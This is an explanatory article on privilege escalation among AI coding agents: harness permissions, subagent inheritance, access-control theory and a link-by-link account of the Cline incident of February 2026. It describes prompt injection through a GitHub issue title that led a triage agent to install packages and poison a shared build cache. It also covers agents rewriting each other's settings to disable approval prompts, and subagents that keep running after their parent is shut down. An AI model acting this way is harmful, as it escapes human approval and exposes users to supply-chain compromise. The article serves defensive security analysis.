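# Privilege escalation when one AI agent can install and configure another

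## What it means for one agent to install or configure another

An AI coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run shell commands, fetch web pages and edit code until it has done what a person asked. The program around the model is called the harness. It provides the tools, assembles the model's input, and controls which of the model's requests are carried out. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and the open-source OpenClaw are harnesses. Programming often requires installing software and editing text files. An agent that can do both can also install a second agent, start one, or write the files that control what another agent may do.

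In computer security, privilege escalation means that a person or program gains rights beyond those it was supposed to have. With agents, the concern is that a chain of them could escalate privileges through steps that each look routine. The first agent in the chain need not be malicious. Agents read web pages, bug reports and package descriptions written by strangers, and text planted there can make an agent follow an outsider's instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from the problem of what happens once the model's decision reaches the operating system. The layer beneath the model can stop an injected model by refusing its actions, but if that layer permits everything, even a well-behaved model can do damage.

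Public evidence on how these chains fail comes from incidents, disclosed flaws in developer tools and pipelines, experiments, and audits. In one incident, in February 2026, a tampered release of the coding agent Cline installed another agent. Access-control theory, which is much older than this evidence, provides the terms for judging it and for designing limits.

### Where an agent's permissions come from

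On a developer's laptop, the harness runs as an ordinary program under the developer's own account. Without other restrictions, the agent could access everything the developer can, including every project, the home directory and the saved keys.

The harness narrows this with approval rules. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes rules that allow an action, deny it, or make Claude Code ask the user. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. The harness enforces these rules, so an instruction in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the harness allows. The permission mode sets the default for actions that no rule covers. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In bypassPermissions mode, nearly everything runs immediately, without the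 user's approval. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, but warns that it does not guarantee safety.

Claude Code's permission rules run inside its own process, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox on shell commands and every process they start, according to University of Vermont guidance for Claude Code users. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's defaults as a sandbox that typically confines the agent to its current workspace, no network access, and an approval policy for anything beyond those limits. Package managers and test runners that Codex starts inherit the same limits.

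The difference matters a good deal once there are two agents. Anthropic warns that a rule against reading a file binds Claude's own file tools and the shell commands Claude Code recognises, but not a script that opens the file itself. A second agent started from the shell is, as far as the first harness can tell, one more such script. The first harness can rule on the command that starts it. After that, the new agent's reads and writes never come before the first harness's rules, and only an operating-system sandbox still holds, if one is on. (Claude Code by default permits a retry outside the sandbox; Anthropic offers a strict setting that turns the retry off.)

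What an agent can do also depends on the credentials it can reach. These include tokens and keys that carry authority on other people's machines, such as those of a code host, a package registry or a cloud provider. A rule about local files doesn't limit what the agent can do with a token once it has one. Anthropic's auto mode restricts access to credentials by purpose. It lets Claude read a project's environment settings file and send the credentials in it to the services they belong to, but blocks Claude from reading credentials that belong to the host machine rather than to the task.

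An agent's configuration is the set of files, much of it plain text, that set its instructions, permissions, tools and hooks. Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at certain events, such as when a session starts or before each use of a tool. The configuration may also name Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, programs that offer tools to an agent through a shared standard. Most of these files are in the project folder or the user's home directory, where any program with the user's rights can normally edit them.

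### Four routes from one agent to another

The first route is installation. When an agent installs a package, the package manager may automatically run an install script supplied by the package's author, with the rights of the account. In auto mode, Claude Code installs without asking any dependencies that a project already declares, which is among the least risky kinds of software installation. But a package can contain an agent, and so can a plugin, which is a bundle of extensions for the harness itself. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, agents that come in a plugin load automatically beside the user's own. For security reasons, Claude Code ignores any hooks, MCP servers or permission mode that such an agent's file specifies. The plugin's author can still include hooks and servers in the plugin's other files, and these apply whenever the plugin is on, so the person who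 enables the plugin still has to decide whether to trust it.

An agent can also start a subagent, a second agent that does part of the task, usually inside the same harness. In the example in OpenAI's *Subagents*, the user asks Codex to review code by starting one agent for each of six points (security, code quality, bugs, race conditions, unreliable tests, maintainability), waiting for them all, and summarising the results. Many coding tools now have this feature, and the software developer Willison (2026) collected documentation for it from seven of them, including Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code. Codex once started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. Current local versions also do so when a project's instruction file or a skill (a reusable set of instructions) calls for delegation, so a file in a repository can now cause a new agent to start.

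One agent can configure another without installing anything. In Anthropic's walkthrough, the user asks Claude to create a "code-improver" agent that suggests better code. Claude writes a file containing the agent's name, description, system prompt, choice of model, and a list of three tools that can read and search but not edit. Anthropic then tells the user to open the file and confirm that it matches the request. This check is worth making because the file is in the home directory, so it applies to every project on the machine, and a running session usually picks up changes within seconds.

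A different company's product can also read the file. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) reports work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who coined that phrase for an attack in which coding agents on the same machine, such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, change each other's settings. Rehberger had earlier shown that a prompt injection could make Copilot turn off its own approval prompts. Vendors responded by blocking agents from changing their own settings, but as of September 2025 this did not stop one agent from changing another's. Claude Code now has a list of protected paths that covers its own folder, the VS Code folder, shell start-up files and the settings of several package managers. An ordinary allow rule does not pre-approve writes to these paths.

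The remaining route runs through a continuous integration (CI) pipeline, the automated jobs that build, test and release software. A trigger, such as a pushed change, a new pull request or a comment, starts the pipeline. The CI service then runs a job, often on a fresh machine, following the steps in a workflow file that the maintainers keep in the repository. The job gets a token, a short-lived credential for acting on the repository. The workflow may also give it secrets, which are credentials the maintainers have stored with the service. To save time, jobs leave downloaded packages and partly built files in a shared cache for later jobs to use. At the end of many pipelines, a release job uses a publish token, which lets whoever holds it release new versions of the package, and users' machines install those versions.

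Some of these jobs run an agent. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation includes a harmless setup in which Codex can only read files and never asks for approval, because nobody is there to give it. For the same situation, Anthropic recommends a mode called dontAsk, which refuses any action that would otherwise prompt the user. Another agent can start such a job without interacting with it directly. In auto mode, Claude is allowed to push to the repository it is working in and open a pull request that fits the user's request. If the maintainers run a reviewing agent on every pull request, opening one starts that agent.

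This route differs from others because the job gets its rights from the workflow, not from whoever triggered it, so an agent with modest rights can start a job with broad rights. Theorists call a program a confused deputy when someone else induces it to misuse its legitimate authority. Anthropic's classifier therefore blocks, by default, workflow changes that would send a secret somewhere new, comments that are themselves commands to an automated system, and merges that no human has approved.

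### What a subagent inherits

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) sorts subagents by the memory they start with: all of the parent's, a selected part, or none. An ordinary Claude Code subagent is close to the last kind. It sees neither the conversation nor the files the parent has read. The parent passes down only the text of the assignment, though the subagent normally also loads the project's standing instruction files. A fork inherits the whole conversation and exactly the parent's tools.

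Unless its file lists particular tools, a Claude Code subagent gets the main conversation's built-in and MCP tools, except for a few that Anthropic withholds from subagents. Background subagents, the usual kind, get somewhat fewer. Omitting the tool list therefore grants broad access. Subagents can start their own subagents, up to three layers deep, with up to twenty running at once and no cap on the total over a session. An administrator can change the depth and concurrency limits.

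The permission mode follows a more intricate rule, in which the parent's mode decides whether the subagent's own file counts:

| Mode of the main conversation | Mode of the subagent |
| --- | --- |
| bypassPermissions, auto, or acceptEdits (file edits run without a prompt) | The same as the parent's, whatever the file requests |
| plan (research only, no edits) | plan, with an exception for some members of agent teams |
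| Manual or dontAsk | The mode in the subagent's file, or the parent's if the file names none. bypassPermissions never takes effect this way, and auto only where it is available |

The bottom row leaves a gap because a parent that must ask before every edit can have a subagent that edits without asking, if the subagent's file sets that mode. The file can also give the subagent an MCP server that the main conversation lacks. Anthropic presents this as a convenience. In its example, a browser-control server is started only for a subagent that tests web pages, which keeps the descriptions of the browser tools out of the parent's context. When a server definition comes from a project's files, Claude Code loads it only after the user has marked that folder as trusted, a check that earlier versions skipped. Definitions in the user's home directory still load without this check.

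In Codex, a subagent takes more of its permissions from its parent. It inherits the current sandbox policy, and choices the user made during the session, including turning off approvals, take precedence over the subagent's own configuration file. If the file omits settings such as the sandbox mode or MCP servers, those also come from the parent. The file can override the sandbox for one agent. OpenAI's example makes an agent read-only, but OpenAI does not say there whether an override can also expand an agent's rights. If a run cannot show the user a new approval request, the action fails and the parent receives the error.

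These are vendors' accounts of how their products should behave in late 2026. They show what the designers intended, but a flaw in the harness can still make the products behave differently.

### Inheritance and escalation

Installing an agent escalates privilege when the new agent can do something without further approval that the installing agent cannot. Otherwise, the new agent has only inherited rights that the installing agent already had.

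The code-improver, with its three read-only tools, stays well within the installing agent's own rights. So does a Codex subagent whose parent is already running with approvals off. Running that way may be reckless, but the parent was doing it before the subagent existed. People are more likely to miss the case where an agent that has to ask for approval installs a second agent, on the same account, that runs every command without asking. Both can reach the same files, but the new one can change them without human review. This is a real gain in rights, even though the operating system treats both agents as the same user. Anthropic's classifier draws roughly the same line. It allows Claude to install declared dependencies, but not to launch an autonomous agent, including another company's, that runs without human approval or without a sandbox.

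A wider grant can be deliberate, as when a user gives the browser-testing subagent its extra server. C is still larger than P, so security depends on how far the parent, or someone who has injected text into the parent, can steer the subagent into using the extra access. Similarly, an agent that triggers a CI job gains only the job's steps if those are fixed, but it may gain much more if it can influence what the job's agent reads.

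Cai and colleagues compare a subagent's access with what its role permits, rather than with its parent's rights. In their model each subagent *b* has a role ρ(*b*), each role has a set of permitted resources τ(ρ(*b*)), and a sound system keeps Access(*b*) ⊆ τ(ρ(*b*)). A subagent may therefore have access that its parent lacks, if its role calls for it, and a subagent that copies a powerful parent's access can break the rule without any escalation in the sense above. Both comparisons are useful, but they give different results often enough that it helps to check which one a given finding uses. The comparison with the parent underlies attenuation, the principle that authority may shrink but never grow as it is delegated.

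Permissions and credentials pass down these chains separately. Permissions are what a harness or an operating system will let an agent do, and they hold only where something enforces them. Credentials work for whoever has them, from any machine, until they expire or somebody revokes them, so tightening an agent's permissions does not affect a token it has already passed on. Often no one decides to pass a credential, because a new process ordinarily receives its parent's environment variables, where developers often keep tokens. In Claude Code, if a subagent's file refers by name to an MCP server the user has already set up, the subagent shares the parent's connection and can reach whatever that connection can reach.

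Trust here means whose words an agent acts on, and no kernel enforces it. A subagent takes its assignment from the parent without seeing the material that shaped it. The parent then reads the subagent's report, which may repeat text from a web page that no human has read. Anthropic's Claude Code adds a header to these reports stating that any instructions or claims of approval inside carry no authority from the user, and a scan neutralizes text that imitates the harness's own messages. In auto mode, the classifier also reviews the report, but a flagged report still reaches the parent with a warning on top. The header and warning work only as far as the model heeds them. If the parent acts on the report anyway, its tool calls must still pass the session's ordinary permission checks, whose strictness depends on the mode the user chose.

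## What access-control theory says about creating and configuring agents

The term *confused deputy* comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler that could write debugging output to any file they named. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used, and Tymshare gave it a licence to write files in the system directory so that it could store them there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

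The customer had no right to write to that file and did not break into anything. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer who started it and the licence, and had no way to specify which one should apply to a particular write. The code was correct until someone added the licence, and noticing the problem would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

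Tymshare tried to patch the problem with a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. But some applications soon needed more than two, and there were kinds of authority other than access to files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each identify a resource and authorise the holder to use it. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, the compiler would have its own for the statistics file, and a typed file name would carry no authority. A University of Texas lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, shows how to do this on Unix. A launcher with limited rights opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. The compiler then needs no ambient authority, which is authority a program has because of where it runs or which user it runs as.

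A coding agent has more sources of authority than the compiler did: the user's request, the account it runs under, and the saved tokens it can find. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) treats prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent uses the human user's authority to act on untrusted text from a tool. Capabilities help agents less than they would have helped Tymshare, because an agent can be wrong about what its task is, while the compiler was wrong only about one file name. An agent that properly holds a capability to push code to a repository can still push an outsider's code there. But the outsider can reach only what the agent's capabilities cover, which may be far less than everything on the account.

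### Can a right ever leak?

In Hardy's example, somebody misused a compiler that already existed. When programs can also create other programs, anyone about to grant a right will want to know where it could end up. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman formalized this question, now known as the safety question, in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976).

Their model is a table. It has a row for each subject (something active, such as a process or an agent) and a column for each object, and each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. A fixed list of commands can change the table. Each command first checks that certain rights are present, then carries out simple operations that enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object. A command *leaks* a right if it enters that right in a cell that did not contain it. A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence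 of commands, however long, leaks that right.

A leak in this sense can be harmless, since ordinary sharing counts as one. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend deleting reliable subjects, those who could pass the right on but are trusted not to, from the table before asking whether the right can leak. Even a well-behaved agent is hard to count as reliable if it reads strangers' bug reports, so it has to stay in the table.

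They proved that the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system and every starting table. The proof constructs a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer with an endless tape. Each subject represents one cell of the tape and owns the subject that represents the next cell. A subject's rights over itself represent the symbol in its cell and, when the machine is at that cell, the machine's state. When the machine moves past the used part of its tape, a command creates another subject. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine in general whether a Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can determine in general whether the right will leak.

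In this proof, create commands let the tape grow without limit. If a system has no commands to create subjects or objects, the table can't grow, and with *g* kinds of right, *s* subjects and *o* objects there are at most 2^(*g*·*s*·*o*) ways to fill it in. An algorithm could in principle check them all, so safety is decidable, but it is still hard to decide. Three kinds of right, five subjects and ten objects give 2^150 tables, or about 10^45. Harrison and colleagues showed that deciding safety without create commands is complete for polynomial space, which probably means that any algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case. They add that safety is decidable but not easy to decide on any real machine, because every real machine limits how many objects it can hold. The same is true of a harness that caps the number of subagents.

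Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also found an algorithm that decides safety for systems in which each command performs only one operation. They called these systems "not terribly realistic". Installing an agent both creates it and assigns rights over it, which no single command in such a system can do. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a mistake in the proof for this special case and another in an argument that linked two versions of the safety question. They repaired both, and the undecidability result stands. They also defined versions closer to what a developer would ask, such as whether a subject that initially lacks a particular right over a particular object can ever get it (for example, whether an agent can ever get the right to publish a certain package). That question is also undecidable in the general model.

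It may still be possible to prove a particular laptop safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to ambiguity in programming-language grammars. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people do prove individual grammars unambiguous, and language designers stick to kinds of grammar for which a test exists. The equivalent for protection systems is to restrict the rules until there is a way to determine whether a system is safe.

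One such restriction appeared in the same year. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer-security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which safety is decidable in time linear in the system's size. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* sets out the rules of this system, called the take-grant model. The system is a graph whose arrows between vertices are labelled with rights. A subject with a *take* right over another vertex can acquire any right that vertex has. A subject with a *grant* right over another vertex can give it any right of its own. Subjects can also remove their own rights and create any number of new vertices. The linear-time test works despite this unlimited creation because rights can only pass along chains of take and grant arrows, which an algorithm can look for in the starting graph.

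Rights can pass between two cooperating subjects whichever way the arrow between them points. Bishop calls a maximal group of subjects connected in this way an island, and every member of an island can get any right that another member has. If two coding agents can each rewrite the other's settings, as Rehberger found with agents on one machine, they are effectively on one island, and limiting one achieves little unless the other has the same limits.

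Take-grant can be analyzed quickly, but Sandhu objected in *The Schematic Protection Model* that it can express only a very specific class of simple policies. He wanted a model that could express more and still be analyzed. In his model every subject has a fixed type, and creation is restricted in two ways. If subjects of type A can create subjects of another type B, directly or through others, then B must not be able to create A. A type may create more of itself, but only if the child is no more powerful than its creator. Sandhu proved that safety is decidable and even tractable under these restrictions, and conjectured that most systems of practical interest would satisfy them.

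A developer's machine may well fall outside Sandhu's result, which doesn't cover systems where two types can create each other. Claude Code and Codex would be two such types if each can start the other from the shell. One could put both harnesses in a single type called "agent", but then every launch would have to leave the new agent no more powerful than the one that started it.

### Effective authority and attenuation

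To see what that requirement achieves, let D(*a*) be the set of things that agent *a* can do directly. Draw an arrow from *a* to *b* if *a* can create, configure or instruct *b*, and let Reach(*a*) contain *a* itself and every agent at the end of a chain of arrows from *a*. The effective authority of *a* is everything that the agents in this group can do between them:

E(*a*) = ⋃ D(*b*), for all *b* in Reach(*a*).

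Editing files with approval and editing them without approval count as separate members of D(*a*). Otherwise, the definition would miss cases where an agent that needs approval to edit files installs one that doesn't.

E(*a*) is also a worst case, because it includes everything *a* could bring about if every downstream agent obeyed. Sandhu's analysis likewise assumes that all subjects cooperate. An agent may refuse an instruction, so *a*'s real influence is usually smaller than E(*a*), but how much smaller depends on the model's behaviour, not on permission rules.

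Attenuation is the rule that D(*b*) ⊆ D(*c*) whenever *c* creates *b*. Suppose for now that creating agents is the only way to influence them, and that nobody's rights grow later. Then an agent can't widen its effective authority by creating others. The proof is by induction. The only agent zero steps from *a* is *a* itself, whose rights are D(*a*). Now assume that every agent *n* steps away has rights within D(*a*), and let one of them, *c*, create *b*. Attenuation gives D(*b*) ⊆ D(*c*), and the assumption gives D(*c*) ⊆ D(*a*), so D(*b*) ⊆ D(*a*). Agents at every depth therefore have rights within D(*a*), so the union of all their rights is D(*a*), and E(*a*) = D(*a*).

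An agent could start any number of subagents, and they could start others, without adding anything to the set. Under this one condition, creation is harmless, even though it made the safety question undecidable in the general model.

The assumption that rights don't grow later does not hold automatically, so Sandhu's definition of attenuation has a second part to deal with it. The first part says that a new subject may not start with more rights than its creator. The second says that the creator may not get a right over the child that it lacks over itself, if others could use that right to pass the child rights they could not pass to the creator. After a revocation, a child may keep a right that its parent has lost, because the proof limits the child to what its ancestors had at the time of creation, which can be more than they have today.

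### Two gaps in the rule

In this example, an agent called Planner has three permissions, *read-repo*, *edit-repo* and *run-tests*. It starts two subagents, Reviewer with *read-repo* and Tester with *read-repo* and *run-tests*. Both subagents have only permissions that Planner already has, so Planner's effective authority is still its original three permissions.

The maintainers also have an agent called Release, which they set up months ago. It has *read-repo* and *publish-package*, and it takes its instructions from a file in the repository. The developer's home directory contains a cloud key. Planner's sandbox blocks that directory, but suppose Tester starts as an ordinary process outside the sandbox.

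| Situation | Does every new agent's permission list fit within its creator's? | Effective authority of Planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner starts Reviewer and Tester, both inside the sandbox | Yes | *read-repo*, *edit-repo*, *run-tests* |
| Release also reads its instructions from a file that Planner can edit | Yes | The same three, and *publish-package* |
| Tester also runs outside the sandbox, within reach of the cloud key | Yes | The same four, and *use-cloud-key* |

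Planner gains *publish-package* without creating an agent. Attenuation does not prevent this, because it only compares a new agent with its creator, and Release already existed. Planner gets the extra authority from *edit-repo*, which looks like an ordinary permission for a coding agent. Whoever assigns permissions therefore has to treat write access to an agent's configuration as equivalent to having that agent's rights. If the maintainers moved the instruction file to where Planner could not edit it, Planner's effective authority would no longer include *publish-package*, as long as Planner had no other way to instruct Release.

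Instructing an agent can have the same effect as configuring it, and the older models include versions of this. Harrison and colleagues describe an "indirect" right, which lets one subject read a file through another subject that has access to it. They count this as a leak even though the first subject holds the read right only briefly. Bishop has separate rules for information that moves without any change in rights. Under these rules, if *x* can read from *y* and *y* can read from *z*, information in *z* can reach *x*. A parent agent is in the position of *x* if it is not allowed to open a file but can read the report of a subagent that is.

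Tester gets the cloud key through ambient authority. Its list of permissions is narrower than Planner's, so a check that compares the two lists will pass. But a process can use both what its creator granted and what its surroundings offer, D(*b*) = G(*b*) ∪ A(*b*), and the check covers only G(*b*). Strictly speaking, attenuation has failed, since D(Tester) is no longer within D(Planner), but nobody would see this from the configuration. If Planner could have read the home directory itself, the key would already have been part of its authority and Tester would have added nothing.

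Ordinary operating systems make this kind of mistake easy. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) point out that systems with access lists generally treat the user account as the subject, and they knew of none that treated each process as a separate subject. Two agents on one developer's account therefore share a row in the table, and any difference in their permissions has to come from an additional mechanism, such as a sandbox. Most of these systems also let a file's owner decide who can use it, and a process running as the developer counts as the owner.

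In the object-capability systems that Miller and colleagues prefer, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice already has access to both of them. Passing a capability therefore never connects two parts of the system that had no path between them before, which gives a kind of attenuation without a separate check. Some proposed tokens for agents would enforce attenuation in a similar way. Alice can also make Bob's access revocable by giving him a go-between that forwards his messages to Carol and that she can switch off. If Bob shares his access with Ted, Ted gets only the go-between, so he loses access when Bob does. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that access-control systems and object-capability systems are fundamentally different.

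### How trust adds up along a chain

Permissions are only part of what passes down a delegation chain. Each agent also has to pass on the task as the person meant it, keep its credentials safe, and not take instructions from outsiders. Call a link sound if all of this holds. Suppose a chain has five links and each is sound with probability 0.95. If the links are independent, all five are sound with probability 0.95^5, or about 0.77. With ten links the figure is about 0.60. (The 0.95 is only an illustration, and real links will differ from one another.)

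If five links each hold with probability 0.95 and fail independently, the chain fails more than one time in five. Without independence, the probability that the whole chain holds can be anywhere from 0.75, if no two links ever fail together, to 0.95, if they always fail together. Dependence is a problem because many links can fail at once. This probability doesn't measure how many fail, so it can make dependence look harmless or even helpful.

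Suppose all five agents use the same token, and each independently keeps it safe with probability 0.95. The chance that the token stays safe is again about 0.77. In the other 23% of cases, at least one agent leaks it, and the whole chain fails because whoever gets the token can act as all five. If the agents instead have separate credentials and fail independently, exactly one fails in about 20% of cases and more than one in only about 2%. All five fail together only about once in three million times, so there are almost always sound agents left that might detect or contain the failure.

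Shared credentials also make failures harder to trace. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, lists shared credentials as one reason an organisation may be unable to tell who authorised an agent's action. It recommends that agents not share credentials with each other or use those of the person they work for.

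Links can depend on each other even when the credentials are separate. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A reviewing agent may well miss what the writing agent missed, especially if both run on the same model. Agents also pass errors along. In Barrak's study of a planner, an executor and a critic, a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes. One reason to expect this, given in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), is that agents carry out any request that does not clearly violate a rule, so a subtle misunderstanding can pass down a long chain unquestioned.

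### Two precedents: Kubernetes and AWS

Administrators of large computer systems have dealt with these gaps for years. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines, groups permissions into roles. Its documentation describes a rule very close to attenuation. A user can create or change a role only if they already have every permission in it, or if an administrator has given them a special permission to exceed this limit. A similar rule covers assigning a role to an account.

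The gap concerns workloads, the programs that Kubernetes runs. A cluster is divided into namespaces, which contain service accounts (identities for programs) and secrets such as passwords and keys. The project's security guidance warns that someone who is allowed to start workloads in a namespace can generally run them under any service account there and give them access to its secrets. Kubernetes compares permissions when a user writes or assigns a role, but not when a user starts a program. This person therefore can't write a role wider than their own, but can start a program that uses a wider role somebody else wrote. The guidance recommends separate namespaces for things that need different levels of trust, which limits the service accounts and secrets a new program can use.

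Amazon Web Services (AWS) took another approach. A virtual machine or other service on AWS can run with a role, and that role may carry more rights than the person who sets up the service has. If AWS did not restrict this, anyone allowed to start a machine could start one with an administrator's role and then act through it. AWS therefore requires a separate permission, PassRole, to give a role to a service. An administrator can limit this permission to particular roles and services. The person passing the role does not need to have the role's rights.

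This is looser than attenuation, which is sometimes useful. A junior developer may need to start a backup service that can read a database the developer should not read. Sandhu similarly allowed for an ordinary user to create a powerful system manager and experiment with it in isolation from everything else. But security then depends on how carefully someone wrote the limits. A user who can pass any role to a machine they control has, in effect, the combined rights of all those roles. PassRole also applies only when a user attaches a role to a service. A user who is allowed to change the program inside a service that already has a broad role doesn't need to pass one, and Planner is in the same position with the Release agent's instruction file.

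For coding agents, the Kubernetes rule is the better default because nobody has to judge which launches are reasonable. When a new agent needs more permissions than its creator has, the AWS approach at least requires someone to decide to allow it. Neither approach covers an agent that can rewrite another agent's instructions.

### Asking an agent and launching one

Reid and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can get something done that it isn't permitted to do itself. In the first, which is the confused deputy problem, it asks an agent that has the permission, and that agent accepts the request as legitimate. They consider language-model agents especially prone to this because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. In the second, the agent configures and launches a new agent and delegates the forbidden action to it. Reid and colleagues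 treat this as a variant that can occur only in systems designed to let agents start subagents. However, an agent with a shell may be able to launch another even if its own harness has no subagent feature, so this condition excludes fewer systems than it seems to.

Reid and colleagues recommend two controls for both cases: narrowing authority at each step of delegation, and checking authorisation again at every privileged action instead of once at the start. Narrowing authority is the main protection against launching, since a new agent with no more than its creator's rights cannot perform the forbidden action either. It helps much less against asking, because the more privileged agent already has its rights from someone else. Protection against asking therefore depends on the check at each action, which must verify that the request has a sanctioned origin. A check that covers only the acting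 agent's permissions would allow the action, as happened with Hardy's compiler.

The repeated check also helps with revocation. Reid and colleagues write that in long chains, changing or withdrawing a permission mid-task has to interrupt the agents already at work. They describe a related failure in which someone shuts down a parent agent but its subagents keep running, unseen and with their rights intact. They propose making shutdown pass from parent to child, limiting agents' lifespans, and capping how many can run at once. Attenuation would not help here, because the subagents could keep running even if each had started with fewer rights than its parent.

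## The Cline incident of February 2026, link by link

In the example above, Planner could publish packages because it could edit a file that another agent took instructions from. Cline is a real, open-source coding agent that developers use as a code editor extension or a command-line program. From December 2025, its repository had a similar weakness, with a shared build cache instead of an instruction file. In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of the command-line program that also installed OpenClaw on the user's machine.

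### Eight weeks from the triage agent to the release

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to triage issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on a project's GitHub page. Every new issue started a CI job in which Claude read and responded to it. Later that month, the security researcher Adnan Khan discovered that a stranger could take over this job and use it to reach Cline's releases, as he recounts in *Clinejection* (2026). He reported the flaw privately on 1 January and followed up three times by 7 February, once by messaging Cline's chief executive, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

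Someone else had found the flaw by then. Michael Bargury investigated the incident with an AI agent's help and published the results as *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). He found a deleted issue in a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened it on Cline's repository on 28 January, with an instruction for the triage agent in the title. About five minutes later the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". The instruction closely resembled ones that Khan had tried on 2 January on his own copy of the repository, which was public at the time. In an update quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Khan stressed that he had tested the injection on that copy and had done no overt testing on Cline's repository.

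On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and for OpenVSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. He forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all its old publishing tokens. It had also audited every release between 21 December and 9 February and found no unauthorised ones.

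At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used a still-valid npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to Cline's security advisory, listed in the vulnerability database OSV as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change from the previous release was an added install script that installed OpenClaw. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the new version 14 minutes after it appeared. The version came from a user account instead of Cline's usual pipeline, and it lacked build provenance, the signed record of which pipeline built a package and from which source. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after its release. Likhith reports roughly 4,000 downloads.

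### What each link could do

The triage agent's limited GitHub token did little to contain it, because a stranger could get the agent to run any program. The token could read the code and write to issues, and the only secret exposed directly to the agent was the key billed for its use of Claude. But anyone with a GitHub account could start the job, the issue's title went straight into the prompt, and the agent had a shell. In Khan's tests, Claude always obeyed an instruction in the title to install a package. The package manager then ran the package's install script before Claude could inspect it.

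The triage job shared a cache with Cline's nightly release job. GitHub lets any job that runs on a repository's default branch read and write the same cache, even if its workflow doesn't use caching, and both jobs ran on that branch. The nightly job published test versions of Cline and took some of its dependencies from the cache. Whoever controlled the triage job could therefore change what the nightly job would run, and the nightly job had Cline's publishing tokens.

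The table follows the route that Khan described. For the first four links, it lists what each could pass on rather than what the attacker did.

| Link | What it was allowed to do | What it could pass on | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue author | Open an issue, with any GitHub account | Text that entered the agent's prompt | Strangers' text and the maintainers' instructions arrived together |
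| Triage agent | Read the code, write to issues, edit local files, run shell commands, use the web | Altered files in the shared cache | It had far more tools than it needed to sort issues |
| Shared build cache | Keep files for any job on the default branch | Dependencies that the nightly job would run | Jobs open to strangers shared it with jobs that had secrets |
| Nightly release job | Build and publish test versions | Publishing tokens, to any code running inside the job | It ran cached files while it had access to the tokens |
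| Publish token | Release any version of Cline's npm package | Version 2.3.0 | It was long-lived and worked from any machine |
| Cline package | Run an install script with the user's rights | OpenClaw | Installation could run new commands without the user's review |
| OpenClaw on the developer's machine | Run commands, use files and browse the web, once set up | Nothing, as far as anyone has reported | The machine's owner had not chosen it |

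The cache gave the triage agent ambient authority over releases, although a reviewer comparing its GitHub permissions with the nightly job's would have found them suitably narrow. The person who opened the issue had even less access, only the right to open issues, but could effectively publish Cline if the agent followed their instructions.

The two jobs would also have failed in different ways. The triage agent was a confused deputy. The nightly job, which had no model to manipulate, would have run altered files, and the code in them could then have read its tokens.

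### Nightly tokens with production rights

Khan found that the nightly job's tokens could do the same things as the production tokens, even though the job published only test versions. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX tie a token to a publisher, which may have many extensions, and Cline used one publishing identity for both its nightly and its production extension. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline released the nightly and production versions of its command-line program as the same package. Storing the nightly tokens separately would not have helped, because their permissions came from the publisher and the package they belonged to.

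Cline did protect its production releases in other ways. The production job took nothing from the cache, and Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases. But these safeguards were part of Cline's pipeline, and someone with a nightly token could upload a release directly to the registry from their own computer, without running Cline's jobs or getting a maintainer's approval.

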